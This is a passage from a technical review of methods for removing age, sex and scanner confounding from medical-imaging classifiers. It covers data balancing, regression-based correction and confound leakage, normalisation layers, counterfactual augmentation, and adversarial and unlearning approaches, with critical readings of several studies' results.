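Yang and colleagues found a much closer relationship between encoding and unfairness than the studies above might suggest. They trained chest X-ray networks on MIMIC-CXR with many settings. Among networks with the same task, those that encoded age more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The correlation was 0.82 for recognising scans with no finding and 0.81 for detecting an enlarged heart.

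This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who compared different attributes, and with Brown and colleagues' finding that fair and unfair networks trained on different data had similar probe errors. A probe score can't show whether a particular classifier has a shortcut. But among versions of a classifier with the same task and training data, the one that encodes the least about age may well be the fairest. The correlation doesn't prove that the encoding caused the unfairness, since the training settings could have affected both.

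Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUROC at the original hospital generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere ranged from strongly positive to negative, and was negative in five. The networks that were fairest at new hospitals were often those that encoded less demographic information. A correction that passes every test on the original cohort may therefore fail on another, so researchers need to repeat the tests there.

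## Balancing the data and regressing metadata out

A network can use age as a shortcut only if age predicts the diagnosis in the training data and also affects the features. Each of the simplest corrections targets one of these conditions. Researchers can weight people differently in training so that age no longer predicts the diagnosis, or subtract the effect of age from each feature.

### Changing who is in the training set

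Three methods remove the link between age and diagnosis in the training set of the worked example:

| Method | Old patients | Young patients | Old controls | Young controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | |
| Matching | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 people discarded |
| Repeating rare cases | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 people appear four times each |
| Reweighting (total weight) | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 200 people carry half the weight |

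Matching can discard fewer people if the groups can differ in size. Keeping all 500 patients, the 100 old controls and 25 of the young controls would also give both groups the same share of old people. This discards 375 people instead of 600, but leaves four patients for every control.

Reweighting keeps everyone and multiplies each person's error by a weight:

weight = (share in that age group × share with that diagnosis) / share with both

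Old patients make up 40% of the training set, so each has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. Young patients make up 10%, so each has a weight of 2.5. Uneven weights make estimates less precise. These 1,000 people provide about as much information as 640 with equal weights, by the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw².

After any of these corrections, age has a weight of zero in the log-odds and the best classifier uses only the disease marker, but a real network may still use age. If it can memorise the 200 people who don't fit the pattern, as in the simulation by Puli and colleagues, its error on them is close to zero, so multiplying that error by 2.5 makes little difference. Repeating their scans doesn't add new examples.

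Stratifying means splitting the data by the confounder and analysing each part separately. Age can't help a classifier given only old people, but 80% of the old people in this example are ill. The most accurate classifiers for the two groups would label every old person ill and every young person healthy, just as the age shortcut does. Researchers therefore also have to balance patients and controls within each part.

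All these methods become harder to apply with more confounders. Two sexes, four age bands, five scanners and two diagnoses make 80 combinations. Some of these may contain no people, and weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

Matching can also produce an unusual sample. More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* that matching men and women on brain size selects people from the extremes of each group. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confound-leakage* that leaving people out can inflate test scores if those people were the hardest to classify.

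### Subtracting the effect of age

A classifier trained on age-matched groups can still make errors that depend on age. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, trained a linear support vector machine on grey-matter maps of 80 people with Alzheimer's disease and 79 controls from ADNI. The groups had almost the same average age (75.7 and 75.8 years), and accuracy was 83.0%. But the patients the classifier missed were significantly younger than the controls it wrongly flagged. Young patients had lost less tissue to ageing, which partly hid the disease, while old controls had lost more.

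Dukart and colleagues corrected for this with residualisation, the same regression method that Sanchis-Segura and colleagues used for head size, but applied to age:

corrected value = value − b × (age − reference age)

The slope b is the average change per year, and the choice of reference age only shifts all the values by the same amount. Suppose healthy people have an average hippocampal volume of 7,000 mm³ at age 70 and lose 50 mm³ a year, so b is −50. A healthy 85-year-old has a volume of 6,250 mm³, and a 60-year-old patient has 6,500 mm³. Judged by raw volume, the healthy person looks more ill. Corrected to age 70, the volumes are:

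- healthy 85-year-old: 6,250 + 50 × 15 = 7,000 mm³
- 60-year-old patient: 6,500 − 50 × 10 = 6,000 mm³

The patient now has the smaller hippocampus, by 1,000 mm³.

Researchers often estimate the slope from healthy controls only, because including patients can remove part of the disease effect. Suppose the disease shrinks the hippocampus by 1,000 mm³ at any age, and a study has equal numbers of patients and controls. The patients are 80 years old on average and the controls 70, with a standard deviation of 5 years in each group. A regression on everyone gives a slope of −100 mm³ per year instead of −50, because the older people are more often ill. Correcting with that slope removes half the effect of the disease, leaving a difference of 500 mm³ between patients and controls.

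Dukart and colleagues had another reason to leave patients out. Early-onset Alzheimer's disease may damage different brain regions from late-onset disease, so a slope fitted to patients would mix the effects of ageing with differences between forms of the disease.

After the correction, accuracy rose to 85.0%, and the misclassified patients and controls no longer differed significantly in age. Dukart and colleagues also compared the 25 youngest patients, aged 69 on average, with all the controls, and found no significant loss of grey matter before the correction but extensive loss after it. For the 25 oldest patients, aged 82 on average, the correction greatly reduced the apparent loss. Comparisons with controls of the same age gave a similar pattern, which suggests the corrected results were closer to the truth.

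### Age correction in a larger Alzheimer's study

Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer’s Disease*, tested the same correction on 297 patients and 340 controls from ADNI and AddNeuroMed, a European study. Their linear classifier used 55 measurements of cortical thickness and regional volume. They compared it with a version that had age as an extra input and with one trained on age-corrected measurements:

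| | Uncorrected | Age as an input | Age-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| Average age of missed patients | 73.3 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| Average age of wrongly flagged controls | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |

The correction only reduced the number of errors from 85 to 75, but it removed the age difference between the two kinds of error. Adding age as an input had a similar effect, probably because a linear classifier can then adjust each volume for the person's age.

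Falahati and colleagues also used the classifiers to predict which people with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Among the 322 such participants in ADNI, accuracy over three years rose from 66.8% to 70.8% with age-corrected measurements.

The correction worked less well for the hippocampus. Among people with mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, corrected volume tended to rise slightly with age, which suggests that the method had added too much to the volumes of older patients. Falahati and colleagues think this may be because older patients' brains shrink more slowly than younger patients' brains, whereas healthy brains shrink faster with age. If so, a slope estimated from controls is wrong for patients. Estimating the slope from patients would avoid this error but could remove signs of the disease.

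### Fitting the correction inside each training fold

The slope is part of what the classifier learns from the data, so researchers should estimate it without using the test set. In cross-validation, they divide the data into parts, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others. They should refit the regression each time, using only the training folds.

Dukart and colleagues first fitted the slope on all the controls, including those later used for testing. They then repeated the analysis with slopes estimated from one half of the controls and applied to the other half. Accuracy still rose, from 82.4% to 84.3%, so the original result did not depend on this leak.

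More and colleagues tested the issue directly by predicting sex from functional MRI, which measures changes in brain activity over time. They corrected for brain size and age, trained linear models on 377 people from HCP, and tested them on 54 others. Without correction, the cross-validated AUROC was 0.84 or 0.87, depending on the feature type.

Fitting the regression on the whole dataset reduced balanced accuracy almost to chance in cross-validation. Fitting it within the training folds reduced performance less and gave estimates closer to the results for the 54 new people. Using information from the test set usually inflates estimates of performance, but here it made them too low. One probable reason is that fitting the regression on the whole dataset forces the remaining correlation with brain size to zero across that dataset. If a small positive correlation remains in the training folds,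 the test fold must have a negative one, so a model that learns the positive correlation will make mistakes on the test fold.

The best procedure was less clear for a different cohort. More and colleagues also tested the models on 484 people aged 6 to 85 who were scanned on a different machine. They applied the original slopes, estimated new ones from the new cohort, and fitted one regression to both cohorts together. The joint regression gave the best results with one type of feature and the worst with the other. Where it did best, the corrected features were still correlated with brain size, so the good result may have come from the confounder. A hospital therefore can't assume that slopes from a research study will work on its own scans.

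### What a straight line leaves behind

A linear correction makes the correlation between a feature and age zero in the data used to fit it, but the feature may still contain information about age. Suppose healthy people lose 25 mm³ of hippocampus a year until they are 75 and 75 mm³ a year afterwards. In a group spread evenly between 65 and 85, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of −50 mm³ a year. After correction, people aged 75 appear to have a hippocampus 250 mm³ larger than people aged 65 or 85. A network could still use this difference to recognise the 75-year-olds.

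Interactions between variables cause similar problems. If men lose tissue faster than women, a single slope corrects men too little and women too much. The method also corrects each feature separately, so it can miss information about age in a combination of features. Kim and colleagues' linear correction for sex in chest X-rays missed information of this kind.

Researchers can add nonlinear terms, interactions or separate slopes for men and women to the regression. But each addition means more coefficients to estimate, which is difficult with only a few hundred controls.

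### When a correction adds the confounder

Residualisation can even put information about the confounder into a feature that barely contained it before. Hamdan and colleagues call this confound leakage. A simple case is a feature with only two values, such as whether a scan shows a certain abnormality. Suppose 51% of old people and 50% of young people have it, so it says almost nothing about age. Correcting for age group subtracts the group's average from each value:

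| | Abnormality absent | Abnormality present |
|---|---|---|
| Old | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| Young | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Each corrected value now identifies the person's age group. A linear model can't make much use of such small differences, but a decision tree can separate all four values because it classifies people through a series of cut-offs. If age predicts the diagnosis, the tree can use age as a shortcut.

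Leakage can also occur with continuous features whose distribution is skewed or has several peaks. Subtracting an average equalizes the means of the two groups but not the shapes of their distributions, and a nonlinear model can learn the difference. In Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, leakage increased with the number of features.

Hamdan and colleagues first tested an extreme case in which the confounder was the correct answer itself. Regressing it out should make prediction harder, but on a dataset about bank customers, the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. They then shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroyed any real relation to the answer. The AUROC was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the correction must have leaked information about the answer into the features. Logistic regression, a linear method, did worse after the correction,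 as expected. With weaker simulated confounders, they found signs of leakage in five of ten datasets.

Their medical example was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which used 6,016 features of recorded speech to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 126 people. Correcting for age, sex, education and depression raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Most of the improvement seems to have come from depression, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. After correction for depression alone, the AUROC was 0.84 even with shuffled features. Fitting the regression only on healthy people did not solve the problem, since shuffled features still gave an AUROC of 0.79.

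Another speech study, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, found slightly better predictions after correcting for sex, age and education, and attributed the improvement to leakage.

Hamdan and colleagues recommend investigating any improvement in score after correcting for a confounder, and repeating the analysis with shuffled features. An above-chance score on the shuffled features suggests leakage, but a score at chance doesn't rule it out. In one of their simulations, leakage depended on how the feature and the confounder varied together, so shuffling the features hid it.

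Accuracy also rose after age correction in the two Alzheimer's studies, but leakage is unlikely to explain the increase. Both studies used linear classifiers, and their patients and controls had nearly the same average age, so information about age would hardly have helped. The risk is greater when researchers give corrected brain volumes to a nonlinear model and the groups differ in age.

### Regression inside a neural network

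Researchers can regress age out of each point of the raw scan before training a deep network, but the network can still recover age by combining the corrected points. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues) instead puts the regression inside the network, as a layer that corrects the learned features during training.

Let f be the values of one feature for all the training scans, and X a table of metadata with one row per person. The layer replaces f with the residual r:

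r = f − Xβ, where β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf

This is the usual formula for linear regression, and β contains the slopes. The difficulty is that the features change after every training step, and the network processes only a small group of scans, called a batch, at each step. A regression on one batch would be unreliable. Lu and colleagues therefore split the formula into two parts:

1. The matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹ depends only on the metadata, so they compute it once from all N training cases.
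2. The product Xᵀf depends on the current features, so they estimate it from the M scans in the batch and multiply by N/M.

The layer keeps a running average of the slopes during training and applies that average to new scans. It can follow any layer of the network, and correcting several layers in turn may remove some nonlinear effects that a single regression would miss.

To protect the signs of disease, Lu and colleagues add the diagnosis y to the regression:

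f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r

They then subtract only the metadata part, Xβ_X. In the hippocampus example, this would give the correct slope of −50 rather than −100, because the regression attributes the patients' extra loss to the disease. This method is an alternative to fitting the slope on controls only, but it assumes that age has the same effect in patients and controls. For a new patient, the layer needs the age but not the diagnosis. The aim is close to conditional independence, although the regression removes only linear effects.

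### Why the batch size matters

Lu and colleagues tested the layer on 2,000 artificial images in two classes. Each image contained the real signal in one part and the confounder in another. A classifier that ignored the confounder could be right at most 83.3% of the time, so higher accuracy meant it was using the confounder. They used the squared distance correlation to measure how much the features still depended on the confounder.

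| Batch size | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy with the layer | Squared distance correlation with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.1% | 89.5% | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 82.8% | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 94.1% | 83.4% | 0.003 |

The correction removed almost all of the dependence when the batch contained the whole dataset, but only about half when the batch contained 200 images. This is a serious limitation for brain MRI, because three-dimensional scans use so much memory that batches are usually much smaller.

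Lu and colleagues also tested the layer on brain scans from three datasets. The network had to classify people as healthy or as having mild impairment, HIV, or both HIV and cognitive impairment. The confounder was the dataset, not age or sex. Compared with a standard normalisation layer, their layer reduced the squared distance correlation from 0.30 to 0.06 but raised balanced accuracy only from 45.6% to 47.5%.

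That small rise combines large gains for some groups with large losses for others. With the layer, the network correctly classified 42% of healthy people, up from 10%, and 74% of people with mild impairment, up from 55%. But its accuracy fell from 62% to 32% for people with HIV, and from 56% to 42% for people with both conditions. The layer did make the features much less dependent on the dataset.

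### Updating the regression with every scan

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, developed a version that doesn't need large batches or the whole dataset at the start. It stores the matrix P = (XᵀX)⁻¹ and updates it for each new person with metadata x:

new P = P − (P x xᵀ P) / (1 + xᵀ P x)

It also keeps a running total of x multiplied by the feature, and multiplies this total by P to get the slopes. The estimate uses every scan so far, not just those in the current batch. One weakness is that the total includes feature values from earlier in training, when the network was different. Shah and colleagues treat the estimate as an approximation and report that it works well in practice.

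They compared the recursive layer with an earlier method that adds a penalty to the training error, so that the slopes are learned gradually along with the rest of the network. In their experience, the strength of this penalty is hard to choose and the results vary a lot between runs.

For a test on ADNI, they trained a vision transformer, a network that divides each scan into patches, to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. The scans arrived in stages according to the year of acquisition, and the confounders were age and sex. The squared distance correlations within each diagnosis were:

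| | Normal cognition | Mild impairment | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Penalty version | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Recursive layer | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Only the recursive layer clearly reduced the dependence on age and sex among patients with Alzheimer's disease, although the uncorrected value for that group is uncertain (standard deviation 0.22).

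Networks without the recursive layer had slightly higher average accuracy. Shah and colleagues attribute this to those networks' use of age and sex, but the layer may also have removed some signs of disease. A test set matched on age and sex would help distinguish the two explanations.

They also compared the methods on 10,686 scans of children, with sex as the label and stage of puberty as the confounder. The batch size was 128, the largest that fitted in memory. The original layer by Lu and colleagues made the problem worse, raising the squared distance correlation from 0.013 to 0.033 for boys and from 0.022 to 0.062 for girls. With the recursive layer, it fell to 0.010 and 0.009. Regressing puberty out of the raw images didn't help, giving 0.017 and 0.024. All these values are small, so there was little dependence to remove, but the result confirms that the original layer is unreliable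 with the batch sizes that brain scans allow.

### Making an older or younger version of a brain

Researchers can train the network on images of the same brain at several ages instead of removing the effect of age. In the worked example, they could create young versions of 300 old patients' scans and old versions of 300 young controls' scans. Every combination of age and diagnosis would then have 400 scans, with no exact repeats.

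Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable modelling of brain imaging by counterfactual augmentation*, built a generator called CounterSynth for this purpose. It takes a scan and a new age or sex, and calculates how far to move each point of the brain. Making a brain older, for example, widens the ventricles. The movements must be smooth and reversible. They shift tissue without changing its brightness, so bright spots caused by disease should remain.

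The generator trains against a second network, which learns to distinguish its images from real scans. A third network checks whether the generated brain looks like the requested age or sex. Pombo and colleagues trained the generator on 15,000 UK Biobank participants and used 15,000 others for the experiments. A separate classifier identified the intended sex in 96.8% of the altered scans, compared with 99.2% accuracy on real ones.

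In one experiment, they tested CounterSynth on age prediction, with few or no men in the training set. All the networks, including the ordinary ones, already repeated scans from rare groups. The average errors for men, in years, were:

| Share of men in training | Ordinary training with repeated scans | With CounterSynth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.14 | 3.89 |
| 1% | 4.27 | 3.51 |
| 10% | 3.92 | 3.43 |
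| 25% | 3.80 | 2.92 |

Altered scans of women reduced the error for men about as much as making real scans of men 10% of the training set. The error for women did not increase.

Pombo and colleagues compared CounterSynth with CF-Net, Zhao and colleagues' adversarial method, on two other tasks. In the first, networks classified sex after training on few or no people over 55. CF-Net improved performance in the worst-performing age group, but only marginally when older people made up 1% or less of the training set. CounterSynth produced larger improvements.

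The second task, which was closer to a diagnosis, was to detect a large volume of white-matter hyperintensities, bright spots that often reflect damage to small blood vessels and become more common with age. When older people were scarce in the training set, CF-Net helped only if they made up more than 1% of it. When people aged 50 or under were scarce, CF-Net didn't improve on ordinary training. CounterSynth helped in both cases.

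CounterSynth had one advantage in this comparison, because its generator had learned what older and younger brains look like from 15,000 additional people, whereas CF-Net had only the unbalanced training set. The results show that this extra information is useful, but not that CounterSynth would do better than CF-Net with the same data.

The result may not hold for Alzheimer's disease either. White-matter hyperintensities differ from the surrounding tissue in brightness, which the generator doesn't change, but Alzheimer's disease alters the shape of the brain, as the generator does. Making a patient's brain look younger might enlarge the hippocampus and hide the disease, while making a healthy brain look older might imitate it. Pombo and colleagues acknowledge that the method could distort diseases that affect shape, and say that researchers would have to test this for each task.

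### Standard fairness corrections in ADNI

Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) applied a set of standard corrections to ADNI data from 600 people with mild impairment and 157 with Alzheimer's disease in *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*. The classifiers used tables of cognitive test answers, daily functioning, genes, demographics and 52 brain volumes rather than raw images.

Reweighting changed very little. It corrected at most one wrong prediction in each of four types of classifier, and balanced accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising because sex barely predicted the diagnosis, with Alzheimer's disease present in 20% of the women and 21% of the men. By the formula above, every weight for the full sample would lie between 0.98 and 1.03.

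A method that adjusts the distribution of each feature to weaken its link with sex did better, raising balanced accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points, depending on the classifier. Adversarial training reached 88.9%, but Neufang and colleagues trained it from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and fairness, so the score looks better than a typical run's would. On their measure of the gap in error rates between the sexes, where zero is ideal, this version scored −0.165, worse than the −0.036 of an uncorrected logistic regression.

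Neufang and colleagues also report that disparate impact, the ratio between the two sexes' rates of an outcome, decreased from 1.167 to 0.823 in the dataset. A ratio of 1 means equality, so the correction replaced one imbalance with another of about the same size in the opposite direction, although they present the change as a reduction in bias.

The test set contained about 227 people, and only about 20 were women with Alzheimer's disease. Changing the prediction for one of these women changes the sensitivity for women by about five percentage points, so most of the differences in fairness between the methods could be due to chance. The cognitive tests also make the task easier than diagnosis from a scan, because ADNI's doctors use some of the same tests to decide who has Alzheimer's disease.

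## Adversarial training against age and sex

Adversarial training adds a second network that learns to predict age or sex from the whole representation, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. The second network can find nonlinear relationships and combinations of features that regression would miss, because regression removes only the patterns its formula describes, usually one straight line per feature.

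### One training update

An adversarial classifier has three parts. The encoder and the disease head work as in an ordinary classifier. The third part, the confounder head or adversary, receives the same representation but predicts age or sex instead of the diagnosis. Training uses a single quantity:

disease error − λ × confounder error

Training adjusts the encoder and the disease head to minimize this quantity, and the confounder head to maximize it. The confounder head can increase the quantity only by reducing its own error, so it learns to predict age as well as it can. The encoder can lower the quantity either by reducing the disease head's error or by removing the information the confounder head uses. The weight λ sets how much this removal counts. If λ is zero, the encoder learns exactly as in ordinary training.

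*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do this, the gradient reversal layer. It sits between the encoder and the confounder head and has no weights of its own. One update works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of scans into representations, which pass through the reversal layer unchanged. Both heads make their predictions.
2. Each head changes its own weights to reduce its own error.
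3. Each head also sends a gradient back to the encoder. The disease head's gradient arrives as it is, but the reversal layer multiplies the confounder head's gradient by −λ.
4. The encoder adds the two gradients and changes its weights accordingly.

Suppose that slightly strengthening one of the encoder's filters would reduce the disease error by 0.3 and the confounder error by 0.5. If λ is 1, the penalty of 0.5 is larger than the gain of 0.3, so the update weakens the filter. If λ is 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the update strengthens it. A high λ therefore removes more information about age, but also more of the cues that reveal both age and disease.

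After training, researchers can discard the confounder head. The classifier then needs only the scan, whereas residualisation needs every new patient's age.

Adversarial training was originally meant to make a classifier work on a new kind of unlabelled data. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) illustrated this in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The new data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. The adversarial network had a second head that predicted which dataset each point came from. It classified all the rotated points correctly, while an ordinary network misclassified some. Medical researchers use the same design, but the second head predicts age, sex or scanner instead of the dataset.

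### CF-Net and HIV

CF-Net, which Zhao and colleagues tested on the HIV study described earlier, modifies this basic design by changing how training measures the confounder head's success and restricting whose scans that head receives.

The usual measure is prediction error, but a large error doesn't mean the information is gone. Suppose three people are 40, 60 and 80 years old. If the head predicts 60 for everyone, its average error is 13 years. If it predicts 80, 60 and 40, the error doubles to 27 years, but anyone could recover the true ages by reversing the order. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (2019), which describes CF-Net's forerunner BR-Net, therefore uses the squared correlation between true and predicted values. The reversed predictions have a squared correlation of 1, the worst possible score for the encoder. The measure also suits continuous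 confounders such as age, which many earlier methods couldn't handle. The goal is mean independence, which means that people with different representations should have the same average age. This is weaker than full independence because the spread of their ages may still differ.

The confounder head trains only on healthy controls. The patients were older on average than the controls, so if it trained on everyone, the encoder could reduce the correlation with age by removing signs of HIV. Among controls, the diagnosis is always the same and can't help to predict age. Zhao and colleagues also had a medical reason for using only controls, which was to remove the effects of normal ageing while keeping any faster ageing that HIV causes. The representation is therefore conditionally independent of age only for controls, since nothing in the training directly prevents it from encoding a patient's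 age.

Each update has three steps. First, the encoder and disease head train on a batch from the whole training set. The confounder head then trains on a batch of controls while the encoder stays fixed. Finally, the encoder trains to reduce the squared correlation while the confounder head stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues set λ to 1 and used batches of 64 scans, each reduced to 64 × 64 × 64 points.

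They tested the classifiers by fivefold cross-validation on all 345 people, and on a subset of 122 patients and 122 controls with similar ages:

| | Ordinary network | CF-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall, younger patients in the subset | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Recall, older patients in the subset | 65.7% | 76.4% |

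The ordinary network did worse when age no longer helped, as we would expect of a classifier with an age shortcut, and it missed almost two thirds of the younger patients. CF-Net did equally well on both groups. Its advantage was statistically significant on the matched subset (p = 0.035) but not on the whole cohort (p = 0.068).

Part of the improvement in recall came from CF-Net classifying more people as ill. On the matched subset, the figures imply that it correctly cleared about 73% of controls, compared with 84% for the ordinary network. The exact gain for younger patients is uncertain, because the two recall figures for CF-Net imply an overall recall of about 70%, while Zhao and colleagues report 75.4%. Even so, the gap in recall between older and younger patients clearly shrank, from 29 percentage points to 14.

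A fresh probe trained on the controls tested whether the representation still contained age information. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CF-Net, and the CF-Net correlation was not significantly different from zero. Distance correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.07. The probe had the same design as the confounder head, so a different kind of probe might have found more age information. The test also didn't cover patients.

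The attribution maps also changed. The ordinary network relied on areas near the ventricles and on the cerebellum, which Zhao and colleagues describe as important markers of ageing. CF-Net relied more on the strips of cortex that handle movement and touch, where other studies have found changes in people with HIV.

### Choosing who trains the confounder head

Zhao and colleagues' second experiment shows how much depends on the choice of people for the confounder head. The task was to predict sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was stage of puberty, because the girls were further advanced than boys of the same age. Neither sex is a natural control group, so they tried training the confounder head on everyone, on girls and on boys. The balanced accuracies were:

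| | Everyone | Matched on puberty | Early puberty | Late puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| CF-Net, head trained on everyone | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| CF-Net, head trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| CF-Net, head trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Two of the three versions did worse than no correction, even on the matched subset. Only the version trained on boys helped, mainly by improving recall for girls in early puberty from 68% to 87%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, whereas few girls had low scores. A head trained on girls would have had few examples of early puberty to learn from.

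Researchers could check the confounder's range in each group before training, but in this study both choices seemed reasonable in theory, and the researchers learned which was better from the results. The gain on the matched subset was only 1.2 percentage points, so the study is better evidence that a poor choice can do harm than that a good one helps a lot.

The third experiment was to predict children's bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays. The boys were on average 16 months older than the girls, and an ordinary network tended to give girls higher ages than boys. Because the label was a number, Zhao and colleagues couldn't train the confounder head on a single diagnosis. They trained it on 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with matching bone ages between 75 and 175 months, repeating some children. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months, and the gap between boys and girls narrowed. Training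 the head on all the children gave about the same accuracy as no correction.

Each of the three experiments had a single known confounder. A study with several confounders would need a head for each or one head with several outputs. Zhao and colleagues say that interactions between confounders need more research.

### Unlearning

When a confounder has only two values, gradient reversal can make the head that predicts it consistently wrong without removing the information from the representation. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, used gradient reversal to remove scanner differences between two datasets. The head that predicted the scanner ended up with an accuracy of 7.2%. Swapping its answers would have given 92.8%, so the representation still contained almost everything needed to identify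 the scanner.

Their own method, unlearning, makes the head's output uniform instead of wrong. It trains the encoder with a confusion loss:

confusion loss = −(1/K) Σ log pₖ

K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the probability that the head assigns to answer k. For two answers, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%. It rises to 2.31 if the head assigns 99% to either answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The reversed gradient, by contrast, rewards the encoder most when the head is confidently wrong.

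Training runs without unlearning until the main task has converged and the confounder head predicts well. If the head had never learned to predict sex, its failures would not show whether sex had disappeared from the representation. Each later update trains the main task, then the confounder head, then the encoder on the confusion loss. The extra steps raise training time from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds per batch.

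Dinsdale and colleagues tested this on healthy people in UK Biobank and the older OASIS collection, with age prediction as the main task. Removing both sex and scanner information reduced the accuracy of a sex classifier from 96% to 54%, close to chance, and did not significantly affect age prediction.

They then made sex and age correlate, so that 80% of people below the median age were women and 80% of those above it were men. This is the harder case and the one that resembles a diagnostic dataset with a confounder.

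| | Age error, UK Biobank | Age error, OASIS | Sex accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.45 years | 4.85 years | 95% |
| Unlearning on everyone | 5.25 years | 5.62 years | 65% |
| Unlearning on a balanced subset | 3.53 years | 4.53 years | 54% |

Unlearning on everyone became unstable after about five passes through the data. The remedy was to apply the confounder head and the confusion loss only to a subset in which sex and age were unrelated, while still training the main task on everyone. CF-Net follows the same principle by training its confounder head on controls. When two scanners had examined people of different ages and the age ranges overlapped by only ten years, unlearning on the overlap alone gave an average error of about 4 years, compared with 10 to 14 years for ordinary training.

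Unlearning can also remove age while the network learns to predict sex. Dinsdale and colleagues represented each age as a bell curve over single-year bins, so that a prediction of 65 for a 66-year-old counted as nearly right. After unlearning, the age head's average error in UK Biobank rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years, while sex accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 95.9%. But guessing one middle age for everyone would give a much smaller error than 17.5 years, since the participants were 40 to 69 when they joined. The large error shows that the age head had stopped working, which is weaker evidence that age was removed than the failure of a newly trained probe would be.

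The scanner and sex accuracies have a similar weakness. To measure them after unlearning, Dinsdale and colleagues continued training the existing head on the frozen representation instead of training a new probe. None of the tasks was diagnostic.

### MUCRAN and scans from routine care

Hospital archives are much messier than research datasets. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (Leming, Das and Im, 2023) describes a network called MUCRAN, trained on 17,076 scans from routine care at Massachusetts General Hospital. It was trained to detect Alzheimer's disease while removing 11 confounders at once, including age, sex, marital status and several scanner settings. The labels came mainly from prescriptions for dementia drugs, so some were probably wrong.

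MUCRAN has a single head that predicts the diagnosis and all the confounders together. The head is trained on the true values, while the encoder is trained on the true diagnosis and a constant, false value for each confounder, as if every patient had the same age, sex and scanner settings. The diagnosis has six times the weight of each confounder.

After training, the AUROC for predicting each confounder was within 0.1 of chance. These figures appear to come from the network's own prediction head, so they are weak evidence of what a newly trained probe could recover.

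Leming and colleagues trained ten copies of each network and averaged their outputs. They then reported accuracy both for all the scans and for those on which the average probability of the chosen diagnosis was at least 90%. For about 3,950 scans of people aged 55 or over, matched on age, the results were:

| | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, confident scans | Confident scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.9% | 68.4% | 1,238 |
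| Network trained to predict the confounders | 56.8% | 62.0% | 1,475 |
| MUCRAN | 57.9% | 79.2% | 706 |

Adversarial training made no difference to accuracy across all the scans. MUCRAN did better only after Leming and colleagues excluded uncertain predictions, which left far fewer scans for MUCRAN than for the ordinary network. A classifier is usually more accurate when it is scored only on the easiest cases, so comparing the 706 most confident predictions from each network would have been fairer.

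The two networks also had almost the same accuracy on all scans in the unmatched test set, 73.6% for MUCRAN and 74.0% for the ordinary network. Both were about 16 percentage points less accurate on the age-matched sample. We would expect a smaller drop for MUCRAN if it had stopped using age and the ordinary network hadn't, although the matched and unmatched samples also differed in their proportions of patients and controls.

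*Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) extended the approach to several kinds of dementia. The training set contained 183,018 images from 11,015 patients, and the test patients came from other hospitals. The network can combine up to 14 images of one patient, including MRI, CT and PET. The adversarial step makes the representation of each image resemble that of the most common type, so that women's scans are represented like men's and PET like MRI.

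Leming and Im combined adversarial training with two other corrections for age. They repeatedly drew age-matched batches for training, and they gave the network the patient's age directly, so that estimating age from the image would help it less. Supplying age this way is similar to the explicit age term discussed earlier, except that the network learns how to combine age with the scan.

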